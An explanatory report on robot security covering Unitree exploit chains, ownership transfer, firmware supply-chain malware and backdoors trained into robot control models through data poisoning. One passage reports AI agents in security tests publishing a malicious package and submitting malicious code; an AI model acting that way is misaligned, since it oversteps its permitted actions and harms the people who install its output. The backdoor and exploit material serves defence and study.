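The connections matter as much to a new owner as the data. The G1 opened the connections within five seconds of starting up and restored them within seconds after an interruption. The program behind the second connection is part of the update system, so Unitree has a standing link for changing the robot as well as monitoring it. This is normal for a connected device, but a private sale would not close the link or reveal it to the buyer.

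The audit also contains evidence in Unitree's favour. Anonymous logins to the telemetry servers failed, and the researchers called the G1's security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. They also credited it with having no secrets built into its software, which is hard to reconcile with the shared keys they describe elsewhere. They recommend defence by AI agents, a field in which Alias Robotics develops its own tool.

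### Saved programs on the Go2

The Go2 robot dog lets its owner build simple programs from blocks in a phone app and assign them to a button on the controller. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two ways to abuse this feature, which Laflamme found with a researcher called Ruikai. On some firmware versions, anyone on the same network could send the robot a program, because the robot did not check who sent it. An attacker could also alter the saved blocks in the phone app's storage. In both cases, the robot ran the program with full administrator rights when somebody pressed the button.

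According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27509 Detail*, a program sent to the robot over the network stayed assigned to its button after a restart. A seller could therefore leave a tampered program on the robot, which would behave normally until the new owner pressed that button. A factory reset would not remove the program if the reset kept saved programs. If the tampered program is stored in the phone app, a household could wipe the robot and then put the program back by restoring its routines from the phone.

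Unitree handled this disclosure much better than the previous one. It replied to Laflamme within a day, reproduced both flaws and opened a centre for security reports in November 2025. On 24 February 2026 it released V1.1.13, which fixed the app flaw, and it introduced stricter checks on programs that users share through its marketplace. Laflamme expects the network flaw to remain in the EDU version, because research and teaching customers want to program their robots freely. That may be sensible for a laboratory, but a second-hand EDU robot in a family home would have the same flaw.

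### UniBLEed and the missing ownership check

In August 2026 Laflamme published UniBLEed, a method for taking over the EDU version of the G1. This time each robot had its own key. A G1 would give an encrypted copy of the key to any device in Bluetooth range, but only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt it. The service checked that the request came from a valid Unitree account, but not that the account owned the robot, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Anyone nearby with a free account could therefore get the key, then use further flaws to take full control of the robot.

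Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots. According to Xakep, the flaws affect G1 EDU robots with hardware revision V1.0 and firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists all firmware up to 1.5.2. Laflamme also showed that one robot could infect another, but he tested this only between two robots in one room, so it is unknown how far an infection would spread through a building full of them.

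An intruder could do more than temporarily steer the robot. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the possibilities Laflamme listed included replacing the onboard AI models, tampering with the movement software and turning off collision detection.

Unitree added an ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, about two months after Laflamme reported the problem. An attacker now needs either an account linked to the robot or a key obtained earlier, and a former owner may well have both. Even if the cloud service refuses to issue the key again, a saved copy remains useful until the robot changes its key or a firmware update blocks the remaining steps of the attack.

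It is less clear whether the firmware has been fixed. Laflamme has not yet confirmed that the September release, version 1.5.5.0 according to Modern Robotics & A.I., fixes the problem. HOL, a site that tracks software vulnerabilities, still listed the fixed version for the G1 EDU as "not reported" in a record last changed on 8 September. Owners have good reason to install the newer firmware, but there is not yet enough evidence to rely on it when buying a used robot.

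### Backdoor or careless design

Makris asked whether Unitree was creating such flaws on purpose or through sloppy development, and told IEEE RAS, "Both answers are equally bad." The immediate danger is the same, since an intruder can do as much harm through an accidental flaw as through a deliberate backdoor. The remedy is different, though. A careless manufacturer can fix its mistakes once it has a reason to, but if the access was deliberate, the owner has to rely on an update from the company that hid it.

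The Go1 tunnel is the best candidate for a deliberate backdoor. Somebody at the company had to choose the service, install its program on the robots and set it to start. AHA! classified the problem as hidden functionality. None of this establishes a hostile purpose, since a support team might install the same program to help customers with faults. According to ZME Science's *These robot dogs kept going viral on social media*, the researchers' report took no position on whether the tunnel was intentional. Unitree most likely installed it on purpose and protected it carelessly. The company's reason for not telling customers is unknown.

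UniPwn and UniBLEed look more like carelessness than deliberate backdoors. Unitree already controls the updates and the cloud service, so it would gain little from a flaw that works only within Bluetooth range and that anyone there can exploit. In UniBLEed, the company had even built an access control but failed to check who was requesting the key. Still, a company could disguise a backdoor as a mistake, and examining the code cannot rule that out.

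Whatever the manufacturer's motive, buyers can ask whether it documents its remote access, whether the owner can see when the access is in use and turn it off, and whether the access ends when the robot is sold. The Go1 tunnel would have failed on all of these. 1X's remote-expert access does much better on the first two. The owner has to let the experts in, and the robot's lights change colour when they are present.

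### An identity for each robot

A robot needs its own identity before control of it can be transferred properly. The manufacturer usually creates a private key inside a protected chip and issues a certificate, a signed statement that links the matching public key to that unit. A server can then tell unit 417 of the rental fleet from unit 418, and someone who breaks into one robot does not get the others' keys.

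Giving each device its own identity doesn't limit who can control it unless the server checks that identity when deciding which commands to allow. Each Shark robot vacuum had a certificate for the company's cloud service, but a researcher known as tokay0 found that a certificate taken from one vacuum could be used to send commands to others in the same cloud region, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported. He demonstrated this on two vacuums he had bought, taking control of one with the other's certificate. The manufacturer, SharkNinja, fixed the permissions in its cloud service by 20 July 2026, and owners did not have to install anything.

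The robot also needs a way to identify whose commands to accept. FIDO Device Onboard (FDO) is a specification that does this for connected devices in general. It comes from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys. No maker of household androids has publicly said it uses FDO. The specification relies on an ownership voucher, a chain of signed statements that records each party the device has passed to since manufacture.

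### The voucher for unit 417

Suppose the manufacturer sells the 1,000 androids to a distributor, which sells them to the rental company. The manufacturer has the key pair *sk*₀ and *pk*₀, the distributor has *sk*₁ and *pk*₁, and the rental company has *sk*₂ and *pk*₂. In slightly simplified form, FDO would handle unit 417 as follows.

1. At the factory, the robot stores a secret *k* and a fingerprint of *pk*₀. The manufacturer writes the voucher's header *h*, which contains an identification number for the robot and *pk*₀. The robot uses *k* to compute a check value for the header, and the manufacturer adds this value to the voucher. Nobody who lacks *k* can make a different header that the robot will accept.
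2. When the distributor buys the robot, the manufacturer adds the entry *e*₁ = Sign(*sk*₀, H(*h*) ‖ *pk*₁), where ‖ means that the two items are joined together. In effect, the entry states that the robot described in this header now belongs to the holder of *sk*₁.
3. The distributor sells the robot and adds *e*₂ = Sign(*sk*₁, H(*e*₁) ‖ *pk*₂). Because each entry contains the hash of the one before, nobody can move an entry to another robot's voucher. The robot can stay in its box throughout.
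4. The rental company registers its internet address with a rendezvous server, which works like a directory. The robot has known how to find this server since it left the factory.
5. At its first start in the rental company's depot, the robot looks up the address and contacts the company. It checks the header with *k*, the first entry with *pk*₀ and the second with *pk*₁. It then has the company sign a fresh random number, to prove that it holds *sk*₂. The robot proves its own identity in the same way, so that nobody can pass off another machine as unit 417.
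6. Over an encrypted connection, the company installs its own accounts, certificates and settings. The robot then replaces its ownership record with a new one based on *pk*₂, and the old voucher stops working.

Before the first start, the distributor could cheat by leaving out *e*₂ and presenting a shorter voucher that ends with its own key. The signatures would all be valid, and the robot could not detect that a later entry exists. The rental company would probably notice, because it would be unable to take over the robot. It should therefore start every unit in its depot and confirm that all 1,000 have accepted it as owner before sending any to customers. After step 6, the distributor can no longer use its key to take control of a unit.

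Three years later, the rental company sells unit 417 to a family. The company resets the robot to its first-start state and signs an entry that names the family's key. Few families run a server or look after private keys, so in practice the manufacturer's app or another service would do this for them and hold the key that proves they own the robot.

A voucher also doesn't cover the software already on the robot. The Go1's tunnel would have kept working even after a perfect transfer, because it didn't use the owner's credentials.

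### Cancelling old access and erasing old programs

Giving a new owner credentials does not automatically cancel the old ones. Before unit 417 leaves the rental company, someone has to check every kind of access that others may still have.

| Access | Who may still have it | How to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Account link | The previous household, on any phone still signed in | Remove the link in the cloud service and close all open sessions |
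| Key for Bluetooth or local control | Anyone who ever obtained a copy | Have the robot create a new key |
| Administrator login | The operator's staff and repairers | Delete every accepted login and add only the new owner's |
| Remote operation | The operator's or manufacturer's staff | Withdraw permission until the new owner grants it |
| Update keys | The previous operator | Install a new root file |
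| Saved programs | Whoever wrote them | Erase them on the robot, in the cloud and in the app's backups |

The robot should accept the new credentials and pass a test before it deletes the old ones. If it deletes the old ones first and the connection then fails, nobody can log in.

Some access needs a time limit as well, because an offline robot cannot receive notice that a server has cancelled a login. Suppose the rental company gives its technicians credentials that last 30 days, and one of them leaves while unit 417 is in storage. The technician could still log in to the robot directly for up to 30 days, or 15 on average if the departure falls at a random point in the period. One-day credentials reduce the average to 12 hours, but the technicians then need a new credential every morning, and an outage at the issuing server would stop repairs within a day.

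The Go2 flaws are a reason to erase saved programs thoroughly. The reset should clear everything that previous users stored and reinstall the rest from a signed release, instead of searching for suspicious programs. A family will lose its chore schedules and room names, and may be tempted to restore them from a backup. A safer design would let saved programs use only a short list of approved actions, such as "go to the kitchen", and never run them with administrator rights. A tampered program could still send the robot to the wrong room at the wrong time, but it could not alter the robot's other software.

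The robot's own confirmation that it has erased everything is weak evidence, because an intruder with full control can make it display the same message without erasing anything.

### When the seller does not cooperate

If the family later sells unit 417 through a classified advertisement and stops answering messages, the buyer has the robot but no signed entry in the voucher. The robot is still set up to accept the family as its owner, so they could watch through its cameras or give it commands from their old account. Stricter ownership checks make the buyer's position worse. Unitree's cloud service, for example, now gives a robot's key only to the linked account. This keeps strangers out, but after an informal sale the linked account is still the seller's.

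The buyer could ask the manufacturer to reassign the robot, much as Apple unlocks phones for customers who can show proof of purchase. But thieves will ask too. Suppose 20 honest buyers cannot reach their sellers and thieves have taken five robots. If the manufacturer resets a robot for anyone who asks, one reset in five helps a thief. If it requires a receipt, which 90% of the honest buyers can produce and 20% of the thieves can forge, it resets 18 robots for honest buyers and one for a thief, leaving two honest buyers with robots they cannot use.

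The manufacturer could catch some of the remaining thefts by notifying the registered owner and waiting 30 days before the reset, which would give a burgled family time to object. A dishonest seller could object too, and the manufacturer would then have to judge the evidence or leave the matter to a court. It is harder to resolve a dispute between former partners, where one has taken the robot, or left it behind but kept the account, because both may have a genuine claim.

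A service that lets the manufacturer reassign a robot to a new owner also gives it lasting power over robots it has sold. An employee who can reassign one robot can probably reassign the rest of the fleet, and so can somebody who steals that employee's login. Requiring two employees to approve each case would help. So would requiring somebody to press a button inside the robot's casing, since an attacker who broke into the manufacturer's systems could not then take over the whole fleet remotely.

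The manufacturer could also let anyone reset a robot without permission, as long as the reset erases all personal data. This would suit honest buyers and repair shops, but it would make stolen robots easy to sell.

The problem is much easier to avoid than to solve afterwards. Before paying, the buyer should watch the robot accept the new account and disappear from the seller's app. An online marketplace could hold the payment until the manufacturer's service confirms the transfer.

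### Moxie after Embodied

The manufacturer may disappear too. Embodied, a California company, sold Moxie, a small talking robot for children that cost about $800. Moxie had no legs and did no housework, but it depended on its manufacturer as household androids probably will. Its conversation came from AI models that Embodied reached through its own cloud service. In December 2024 the company announced that a funding round had fallen through and that it would close. Without the servers, the robots would no longer be able to hold a conversation.

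Embodied then offered OpenMoxie, open-source software that an owner can run on a home computer in place of the company's servers. Moxie first needed an update that let it connect to a different server, which Embodied had to deliver while its update service was still running. Owners also needed an account with an AI company (OpenAI in the original version) and enough technical skill to set everything up.

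OpenMoxie moved control of the robot's conversation from the company, Embodied, to whoever runs the new server. That person, a parent in most families, can decide how the robot talks to a child. If the family sells the robot and it still connects to their server, the seller keeps that control. To prevent this, the buyer has to connect the robot to a different server as well as reset it.

Running a robot's server does not give an owner the keys to sign new firmware. OpenMoxie replaced Moxie's cloud service, but Embodied is not known to have given owners those keys. If someone finds a flaw in Moxie's start-up code or operating system, volunteers may be able to write a fix but have no official way to install it.

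The timing would be harder for an android, because a robot that is in storage, in transit or switched off when the final update goes out may miss it. If 95% of the 1,000 units in the rental fleet installed the update before the servers closed, 50 would still lack it. The obvious precaution is to build and test the alternative server while the company is financially healthy, and to let owners choose it in the settings from the beginning.

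### iRobot's change of owner

iRobot, the American company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, took the opposite path. It filed for bankruptcy protection in December 2025 with a plan to transfer all its shares to Picea, a Chinese company that was both its main contract manufacturer and its largest lender. The transfer went through in early 2026. iRobot had told customers that it expected no disruption to its app or product support.

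When iRobot was sold, Roomba owners did not have to do anything, and their robots could not detect the change. iRobot remained the same legal entity, so it could keep the same signing keys, servers and customer accounts. An ownership voucher would not have shown the sale either, because it records which key controls a device, and a share sale changes who owns the company without changing that key.

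Continuity was mostly good for customers, because working Roombas kept getting updates. But the sale also combined two roles. A contract manufacturer normally builds what its client designs, and the client approves the software. Picea, the manufacturer, now owns its client. There is no public evidence that Picea has misused this position, and having just paid for the brand, it has good commercial reasons not to. Still, if household androids followed the same pattern, one owner could control the factory, the signing keys and the update servers. Using separate keys for separate roles would then offer little protection, because everyone who held them would report to that owner.

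### Signing keys and servers after a failure

The kind of transaction largely determines who ends up with control.

| Event | Who gets the signing keys | Who runs the update servers |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the company's shares | The same company, under a new owner | The same company, under a new owner |
| Sale of its assets | Whoever buys them, if the contract includes them | Possibly a different buyer |
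| Closure with a successor project | Often nobody, unless the company hands them over | Owners or volunteers |
| Closure without a successor | Former staff, the administrator or nobody | Nobody |

Robots in the last row will never get another security fix if nobody has the keys. If a former employee kept a copy, that person could sign software that every robot in the fleet would accept, and no company would be left to notice or replace the keys. Even with the official servers switched off, a repairer or reseller could install the signed package by hand.

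An administrator who treats signing keys as ordinary property could add to the problem by selling them to the highest bidder. That buyer might want the customer data or the chance to sell subscriptions, and have no interest in maintaining motor firmware. The robots' owners may not be among the creditors who have a say in the sale.

A large customer can negotiate over this before signing the contract. The rental company could ask the manufacturer to deposit its source code, build tools and a share of the signing keys with an escrow agent, an independent party that releases them if the manufacturer fails. The build tools are easy to forget, but the keys may be of little use without them. The deposit also has to stay current. If the manufacturer replaces its keys in the second year and the agent still has those from the first, the rental company will discover this only after the manufacturer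 has failed, when it is too late to correct the deposit.

Escrow gives thieves another place to steal the keys, so the escrow agent should hold fewer keys than are needed to sign an update. If an update needs three of five keys, the agent, the rental company and a third party, perhaps an independent testing laboratory, could hold one each. Together they could approve a security fix after the manufacturer had closed, but no two of them could change the robots alone.

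Private households have no such bargaining power. They could benefit if the manufacturer signed a final update that lets each owner add their own key, and deposited it with the escrow agent. But if the update leaked while the manufacturer was still in business, anyone with access to a robot could use it to install their own software. The robot should therefore accept the update only with a second signature, which the agent would add after confirming that the company had closed.

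## Alterations made by suppliers or during the build

A rental company that cancels every old login and installs its own update keys can still send altered software to all 1,000 of its androids. If someone alters the software before the company signs it, the altered version will pass every later signature check.

Several parties handle a robot's software before anyone signs it. Programmers write source code, the human-readable form of a program, and combine it with components from other companies and open-source projects. A build system turns the source code into files that a processor can run and packs them into an image, a single file with everything that goes on the robot's storage. An outside supplier may then add a feature to the finished image. The known cases of tampering at these stages involve phones, TV boxes and business software.

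### Triada and the phone makers' system images

The closest precedent comes from cheap phones that run Google's Android operating system, which is unrelated to humanoid robots. Triada first appeared in 2016 as malware that broke into older phones to install apps and show ads. Google made such break-ins harder, and in the summer of 2017 a version appeared that was already installed in the system of new phones. The Russian security firm Dr.Web found it on phones from the Chinese makers Leagoo and Nomu, according to TechTarget.

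Google's *PHA Family Highlights* (2019) explains how the Triada malware came to be preinstalled on phones. Phone makers sometimes want a feature that standard Android lacks, such as face unlock. They may hire an outside firm to develop it and send that firm the whole system image. Google believes that a firm using the name Yehuo or Blazefire returned the image with Triada inside. Google bases this on its own analysis and does not name the phone makers or say how many phones they sold.

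The attackers added one call to the Triada backdoor inside the function that apps use to write log entries. Apps do this many times a second, so the backdoor ran almost constantly, inside whichever app was writing an entry at the time. Running inside other apps also gave Triada a permission it needed, which Android gives only to apps signed with the phone maker's certificate. The attackers never had that certificate, so they ran their code inside a system app that already had the permission.

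A robot's programs also write log entries constantly. A similar change to a shared logging library could run inside the program that sends joint commands, with that program's permissions, while leaving the manufacturer's movement software unchanged.

The phone makers followed Google's instructions and removed Triada by sending out clean system images as ordinary updates. Google also advised them to trace all third-party code to its source, allow only the changes that a requested feature needs, and review the security of the whole image after each addition.

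### BADBOX 2.0, Keenadu and XCPE

Triada's code reappeared in BADBOX, a network of infected phones, tablets and TV boxes that the security firm HUMAN exposed in 2023. Its report *Trojans All the Way Down* said that someone installed a Triada-based backdoor after the devices were manufactured and before they reached resellers in sealed packaging. HUMAN observed more than 74,000 infected devices.

Its successor, BADBOX 2.0, is far larger. The FBI's public warning *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity* (2025) put it at "millions" of devices, including projectors and digital picture frames. A month later, Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) put it at more than 10 million, none of them certified by Google. Researchers have since disrupted a third version, but Help Net Security's *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners'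 home internet* (2026) gives no device count.

According to the FBI, criminals infected BADBOX 2.0 devices either before sale or during set-up, when the owner downloaded a required app that contained malware. A buyer who checked only the factory image would have missed the malware in that app.

Keenadu, a backdoor that Kaspersky described in February 2026, is a clearer case of tampering during the build. Somebody added a malicious component disguised as code from the chip maker MediaTek, according to Sophos' *Android devices ship with firmware level malware* (2026). The tablet makers' build systems included it like any other part. The infected firmware carried valid signatures, and in several cases the makers' own updates delivered it, according to The Hacker News' *Keenadu Firmware Backdoor Infects Android Tablets via Signed OTA Updates* (2026).

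In February, Kaspersky knew of 13,715 users affected by the Keenadu malware. By November, Keenadu was preinstalled on more than 220,000 devices, according to *Preinstalled Keenadu malware turns up on 220,000+ Android devices* (Markovic, 2026). The two figures may count different things, so they don't prove that Keenadu spread sixteenfold in nine months.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* accuses Videostrong, a Chinese maker of TV boxes, of building a backdoor into more than 1.3 million devices and selling access to criminals. Google rules out a rogue employee because the malware appeared in many models over several years. DonanımHaber's *Cihazlar Türkiye’de de satılıyor! 1,3 milyon Android cihazı botnet ağına dönüştü* reports that the backdoor ran as a system app signed with the manufacturer's key, and lists telehealth devices among the infected products.

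Some of these boxes passed Google's certification tests because Videostrong loaded the malicious code only after a device's first start. Google has since changed its review. The server run by Keenadu's operators sent no malicious modules for the first two and a half months, so a company that tested a tablet for two weeks would probably have seen nothing unusual.

The criminals behind all these networks wanted money from fake ad views and from renting out their victims' internet connections, so they had good reason to keep the devices working normally. None of the cases shows anyone altering how a machine moves, though the same access to an android's main computer would have been enough to do so.

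### SolarWinds

The best-known attack on a build system hit SolarWinds, a Texas company whose program Orion monitors business networks. Hackers got into the system and in late 2019 added harmless code to Orion, apparently as a rehearsal. From March 2020, Orion updates contained a backdoor. SolarWinds signed them as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed them before the security firm FireEye uncovered the attack that December. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

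The security firm CrowdStrike, which helped to investigate, found a program on the build server that replaced one source file with an altered copy whenever an Orion build began, then restored the original when the build finished. Reviewing the company's stored source code would not have revealed the change.

The hackers went on to break into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, and left most of the 18,000 alone. Someone who altered the rental fleet could be just as selective. Suppose all 1,000 units had the backdoor but the attacker used it in only five homes. If the company recalled 20 units at random and looked for strange behaviour, it would have about a 10% chance of picking at least one of the five. Comparing the software would work much better, since the altered file would be on every unit.

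### AI agents as attackers

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks on their own, became another source of such attacks in 2026. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 had created a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python packages, during security tests that the company had set up wrongly. The package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a maintainer, the person who decides which changes a software project accepts, rejected an agent's malicious code, as Business Standard reported in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (2026). One rejection doesn't show how reliably human review would stop such code, and agents can make many more attempts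 than people can. A reviewer who catches 99% of malicious contributions would still let through an average of five in 500. Neither incident is known to have involved robot software, though much robot software is written in Python and uses public packages.

### Checking a build before signing it

Before the rental company signs a release, it can run a series of checks, usually starting with a software bill of materials (SBOM). This is a list of every component in the image, with its version, supplier and preferably its hash. If someone later finds a flaw in a speech library, the company can search the list and learn within minutes whether its robots use that library.

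A parts list is less useful against a component whose origin has been falsified. Keenadu's component would probably have appeared on the list as MediaTek code. To catch it, the tablet maker would have had to ask MediaTek for the hash of the genuine component and compare it with the hash of the one it had received. A dishonest supplier can also leave its malware off the list, so the company should generate its own list from the image and look for files that don't belong to any component on the supplier's list.

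The next step is a signed provenance statement for the build, which records the hash of the finished image, the exact version of the source code, the build system and the instructions it followed. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification that began at Google, grades how far others can trust such a statement. At level 1 the statement only has to exist. At level 2 a dedicated build service signs it, so an employee cannot build an image on a laptop and write the statement by hand. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing key away from the build's own steps, so that a malicious component running during the build can't forge the statement.

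A single statement describes a single build, but an android's image may go through several companies. in-toto, a framework that Justin Cappos of The Update Framework helped to develop, links the steps together. The rental company first signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Suppose the plan has three:

1. The programmers finish the source code and sign a record of its hash, *a*.
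2. The build service signs a record that it took in *a* and produced files with the hash *b*.
3. The packaging team signs a record that it took in *b* and produced an image with the hash *c*.

Anyone with the plan can then check that the right party signed each record, that each step's output matches the next step's input, and that *c* is the hash of the image awaiting approval. If somebody replaces a file between the build and the packaging, the input in the packaging team's record won't match *b*.

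These records are useful only if something rejects images that fail the checks. The company therefore needs a written policy and a program that applies it before anyone can use the signing key. The policy might accept only images that one named build service made from the main copy of the source code, with two programmers approving every change. The program should run on a different machine from the build, because an intruder who controlled the build machine could otherwise switch it off. The company will also need an emergency procedure, because if employees can skip the policy for urgent fixes, an attacker can bypass it by inventing one.

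The most demanding check is an independent rebuild, in which a second party builds the same source code on its own machines and compares the result with the first image. If the two match bit for bit, an attacker who tampered with the build would have had to alter both in the same way. SolarWinds adopted a version of this check after the attack and now builds its software in parallel on separate systems.

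Most software doesn't rebuild identically without some work. Compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code, may record the time of the build or the name of the folder, and some tools process files in an unpredictable order. These differences can hide tampering. If 150 files differ on every rebuild, a malicious change to one of them won't stand out. Engineers can remove most of the differences by using the same recorded date, file order and tool versions for every build.

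Both builders may also use the same compiler. If someone has tampered with it, both will produce the same altered image and the comparison will succeed, so the second builder should get its tools from a different source where it can. A rebuild shows only that the image matches the source code, so it will reproduce any backdoor written into the source. Learned models need separate treatment because training the same model twice rarely gives identical files.

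### What each control would have caught

How well the controls would have worked in the three main cases depends largely on who was willing to use them.

| Control | Triada | BADBOX 2.0 | SolarWinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts list | Only if the phone maker had compared it with the actual contents of the image | No | No, because the attackers altered a component that belonged there |
| Signed provenance and a policy that checks it | Yes, if the phone maker had accepted only images from its own build system | Only if retailers had refused devices without it, and not if the manufacturer took part | Probably not, because the statement would have named the right source code and the right server |
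| Independent rebuild | Yes, if the supplier had handed over its source code for review | Yes for altered factory images, if their source code was available; no for apps downloaded during set-up | Yes, unless the attackers controlled both build systems |

The SolarWinds attack is the hardest case for provenance. With in-toto, the build server would have recorded the hash of the clean source file, and the swap would have happened during the build step, which in-toto doesn't monitor. SLSA's level 3 might have helped by giving each build a fresh, isolated machine, so that the hackers' program could not stay on the server between builds. But hackers who controlled the build service itself could have defeated that too.

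Triada would have been the easiest to prevent, because the phone makers had the original image and could have compared it with the one they got back. BADBOX 2.0 is mainly a problem of incentives, since the companies that sold millions of uncertified boxes had no interest in checking them, and the buyers had no way to check for themselves.

An attack by the manufacturer, which Google alleges against Videostrong, would defeat almost all of these safeguards, because the company that plants the backdoor also writes the parts list, runs the build system and signs the provenance statement. Only an outsider with access to the source code could rebuild the software and expose the difference between the source and what was shipped. Google wants retailers and distributors to demand independent security audits of contract manufacturers, according to invidis' *Cybersecurity* (2026). A fleet buyer could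 write such an audit, and a right to rebuild the software, into its contract.

### An image returned by a speech supplier

Suppose the rental company's androids have trouble recognizing the speech of customers who have had strokes. The company hires a supplier of speech software, sends it the complete image of release 42 and gets the image back three weeks later with better speech recognition. The company signs whole images itself, so the androids in 1,000 homes will accept every change the supplier made.

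The company has to unpack both images and compare them file by file, because their hashes would differ even if the supplier had made only the intended changes. It has to use the copy of release 42 that it kept, not one the supplier sends.

Release 42 contained 12,000 files. Before work began, the supplier agreed in writing to add 38 files and change three. The image it returned has 12,039 files, of which 11,995 are identical to the originals, five have changed and 39 are new.

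| Part of the image | What the agreement allows | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| Speech program and its model | 38 new files | 38 new files |
| Start-up list, microphone settings and command program | 3 changed files | 3 changed files |
| Start-up code, motor firmware, policy and update keys | No change | No change |
| Build information | No change | 1 changed file, with a new date |
| Accepted administrator logins | No change | 1 new file |
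| Shared logging library | No change | 1 changed file |

The new date is probably harmless, though somebody should confirm that nothing else in the file has changed. The supplier's engineers would have needed a way into their test robot, and one of them may have forgotten to remove the extra login. It would still let the supplier log in to every robot that has it, even if there were 1,000 of them in people's homes. The changed logging library is the most worrying, because speech recognition doesn't require that change and it can affect every program that uses the library. The company should reject the image and ask for an explanation, but it shouldn't assume that the supplier is guilty, because an intruder in the supplier's build system could have made the change without the supplier's knowledge.

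The comparison also has to cover file permissions and start-up code. A file can have the same contents as the original but now run with administrator rights, and start-up code often sits in a separate area of storage that an ordinary file comparison skips. The three permitted changes need checking too, since an agreement to edit the start-up list doesn't cover every program that someone might add to it.

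Even if the changes match the agreement exactly, the company still won't know what the 38 new files do. If the supplier shares its source code, the company can review it and rebuild the speech program from it. A supplier that wants to protect its code might let an independent laboratory do this instead. The company can also limit what the speech program can do. The program needs the microphone and a way to pass recognised words to the command program. It doesn't need to open internet connections or send joint commands, and the operating system can block both. A backdoor in the speech program could still send the command program an instruction that nobody gave, such as one to unlock the front door, so the command program should ask for confirmation before doing anything risky.

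The company could have avoided most of this work by never sending the whole image. The supplier could develop its software against a simulated robot and return only the speech package, which the company would add to its own clean copy of release 42. The package could be signed with a separate key that isn't valid for the rest of the system. This arrangement makes the supplier's job harder, because speech recognition has to cope with the noise of the robot's own motors, which a simulation may reproduce badly. The engineers would probably ask for a real robot to test on. The company can lend them one, as long as it accepts only the speech package back and erases the robot before it goes to another home.

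## Altered behaviour carried in the learned model

A file comparison exposed the speech supplier's extra changes but would be of little use on the robots' learned policy. If the rental company sends the policy out for further training, the file comes back the same size with most of its numbers changed by the training, so a harmful change would be mixed in with the useful ones.

The harmful change might be a backdoor, a hidden response that somebody has trained into the policy. The robot works normally until it encounters the trigger, an object, phrase or other condition that sets off the response. There is no publicly known case of a backdoored policy in a customer's robot, but researchers have built such policies and tested them in simulators and on real robot arms.

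### How a policy is made

Many new policies for household tasks are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA takes a camera image *v* and an instruction *l*, such as "put the cup in the sink", and computes an action *a* = *f*(*v*, *l*; θ). The weights θ are the numbers that training adjusts. For a single arm, *a* is usually seven numbers: three to move the hand, three to turn it and one for the gripper. An android has two arms and a body to balance, so it needs many more.

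OpenVLA, an open model used in most of the experiments below, has 7 billion weights. A policy based on it goes through four steps.

1. **Pretraining.** OpenVLA's developers started with Llama 2, a language model that Meta had already trained on text, and added components that process images.
2. **Demonstrations.** They trained the combined model on 970,000 recordings of real robots doing tasks. This produced a base model, which anyone can download.
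3. **Fine-tuning.** A company that wants a robot for its own tasks records demonstrations of them and trains the base model further.
4. **Compression.** An engineer rounds the weights so that the policy fits on the robot's computer. At 16 bits each, 7 billion weights take up 14 gigabytes; at 4 bits, they take up 3.5.

The rental company might download the base model from a public library, hire a contractor to record demonstrations, rent a training service for fine-tuning and pay a consultant to compress the model. Four other parties would have had a chance to change how 1,000 androids move before the company signed the model as its own.

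### Why the ordinary code stays the same

Fine-tuning searches for weights that make the policy imitate its demonstrations. With *N* examples, it minimises the average error

(1/*N*) × Σ error(*f*(*vᵢ*, *lᵢ*; θ), *aᵢ*),

where *aᵢ* is the movement recorded in example *i*. The calculation treats every recorded movement as correct. If a few recordings have a trigger in view and the arm doing something else, the policy learns that response too. Planting such examples is called data poisoning.

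The program that runs the policy does the same multiplications and additions whatever the weights are. A backdoor in the weights therefore needs no extra login or altered library, and the operating system and motor firmware can match their approved releases exactly. Build provenance would confirm that the right training program ran on the right server, but not that the demonstrations were free of malicious examples.

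Compression can also change how a model behaves. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich built language models that behaved normally at full precision but maliciously after a user rounded the weights with standard tools. That result concerned text, but it is a good reason for the rental company to test the compressed policy its robots run.

### Backdoors in simulators and on real arms

Attackers could be at several points in the model's supply chain. *BadVLA* (2025), the first backdoor method designed for vision-language-action models, assumes a dishonest training service. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) assumes a dishonest publisher of the base model, who has no influence over what later users do with it. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls the fine-tuning but poisons only 1% of the demonstrations.

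| Experiment | Tested on | Normal tasks without the trigger | Backdoor success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | OpenVLA, in simulation | 96%, against 97% for a clean policy | 98% |
| Zhou and colleagues | OpenVLA, in simulation | 95%, against 96% | 95%, after clean fine-tuning by the next party |
| Zhou and colleagues | OpenVLA, on a real Franka arm | 28%, against 29% | 80%, after clean fine-tuning |
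| Huang and colleagues | Four models, in simulation | 87%, against 91% | 78% |
| Huang and colleagues | The model π0.5, on a real AgileX arm | 60%, against 63% | 58% |

The last column mixes two measures. *BadVLA* and Zhou and colleagues use an attack success rate, which combines the damage done by the trigger with how well the policy works without it. On one set of simulated tasks, for example, the backdoored policy of Zhou and colleagues succeeded in 95.6% of attempts without the trigger and 2.0% with it. A clean policy managed 96.9% and 96.2% in the same two conditions. The attack success rate is therefore

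(1 − 2.0/96.2) × (95.6/96.9) ≈ 0.966, or 96.6%.

This measure counts failures at the assigned task, so an arm that stopped moving when the trigger came into view would score as high as one that threw a cup across the room.

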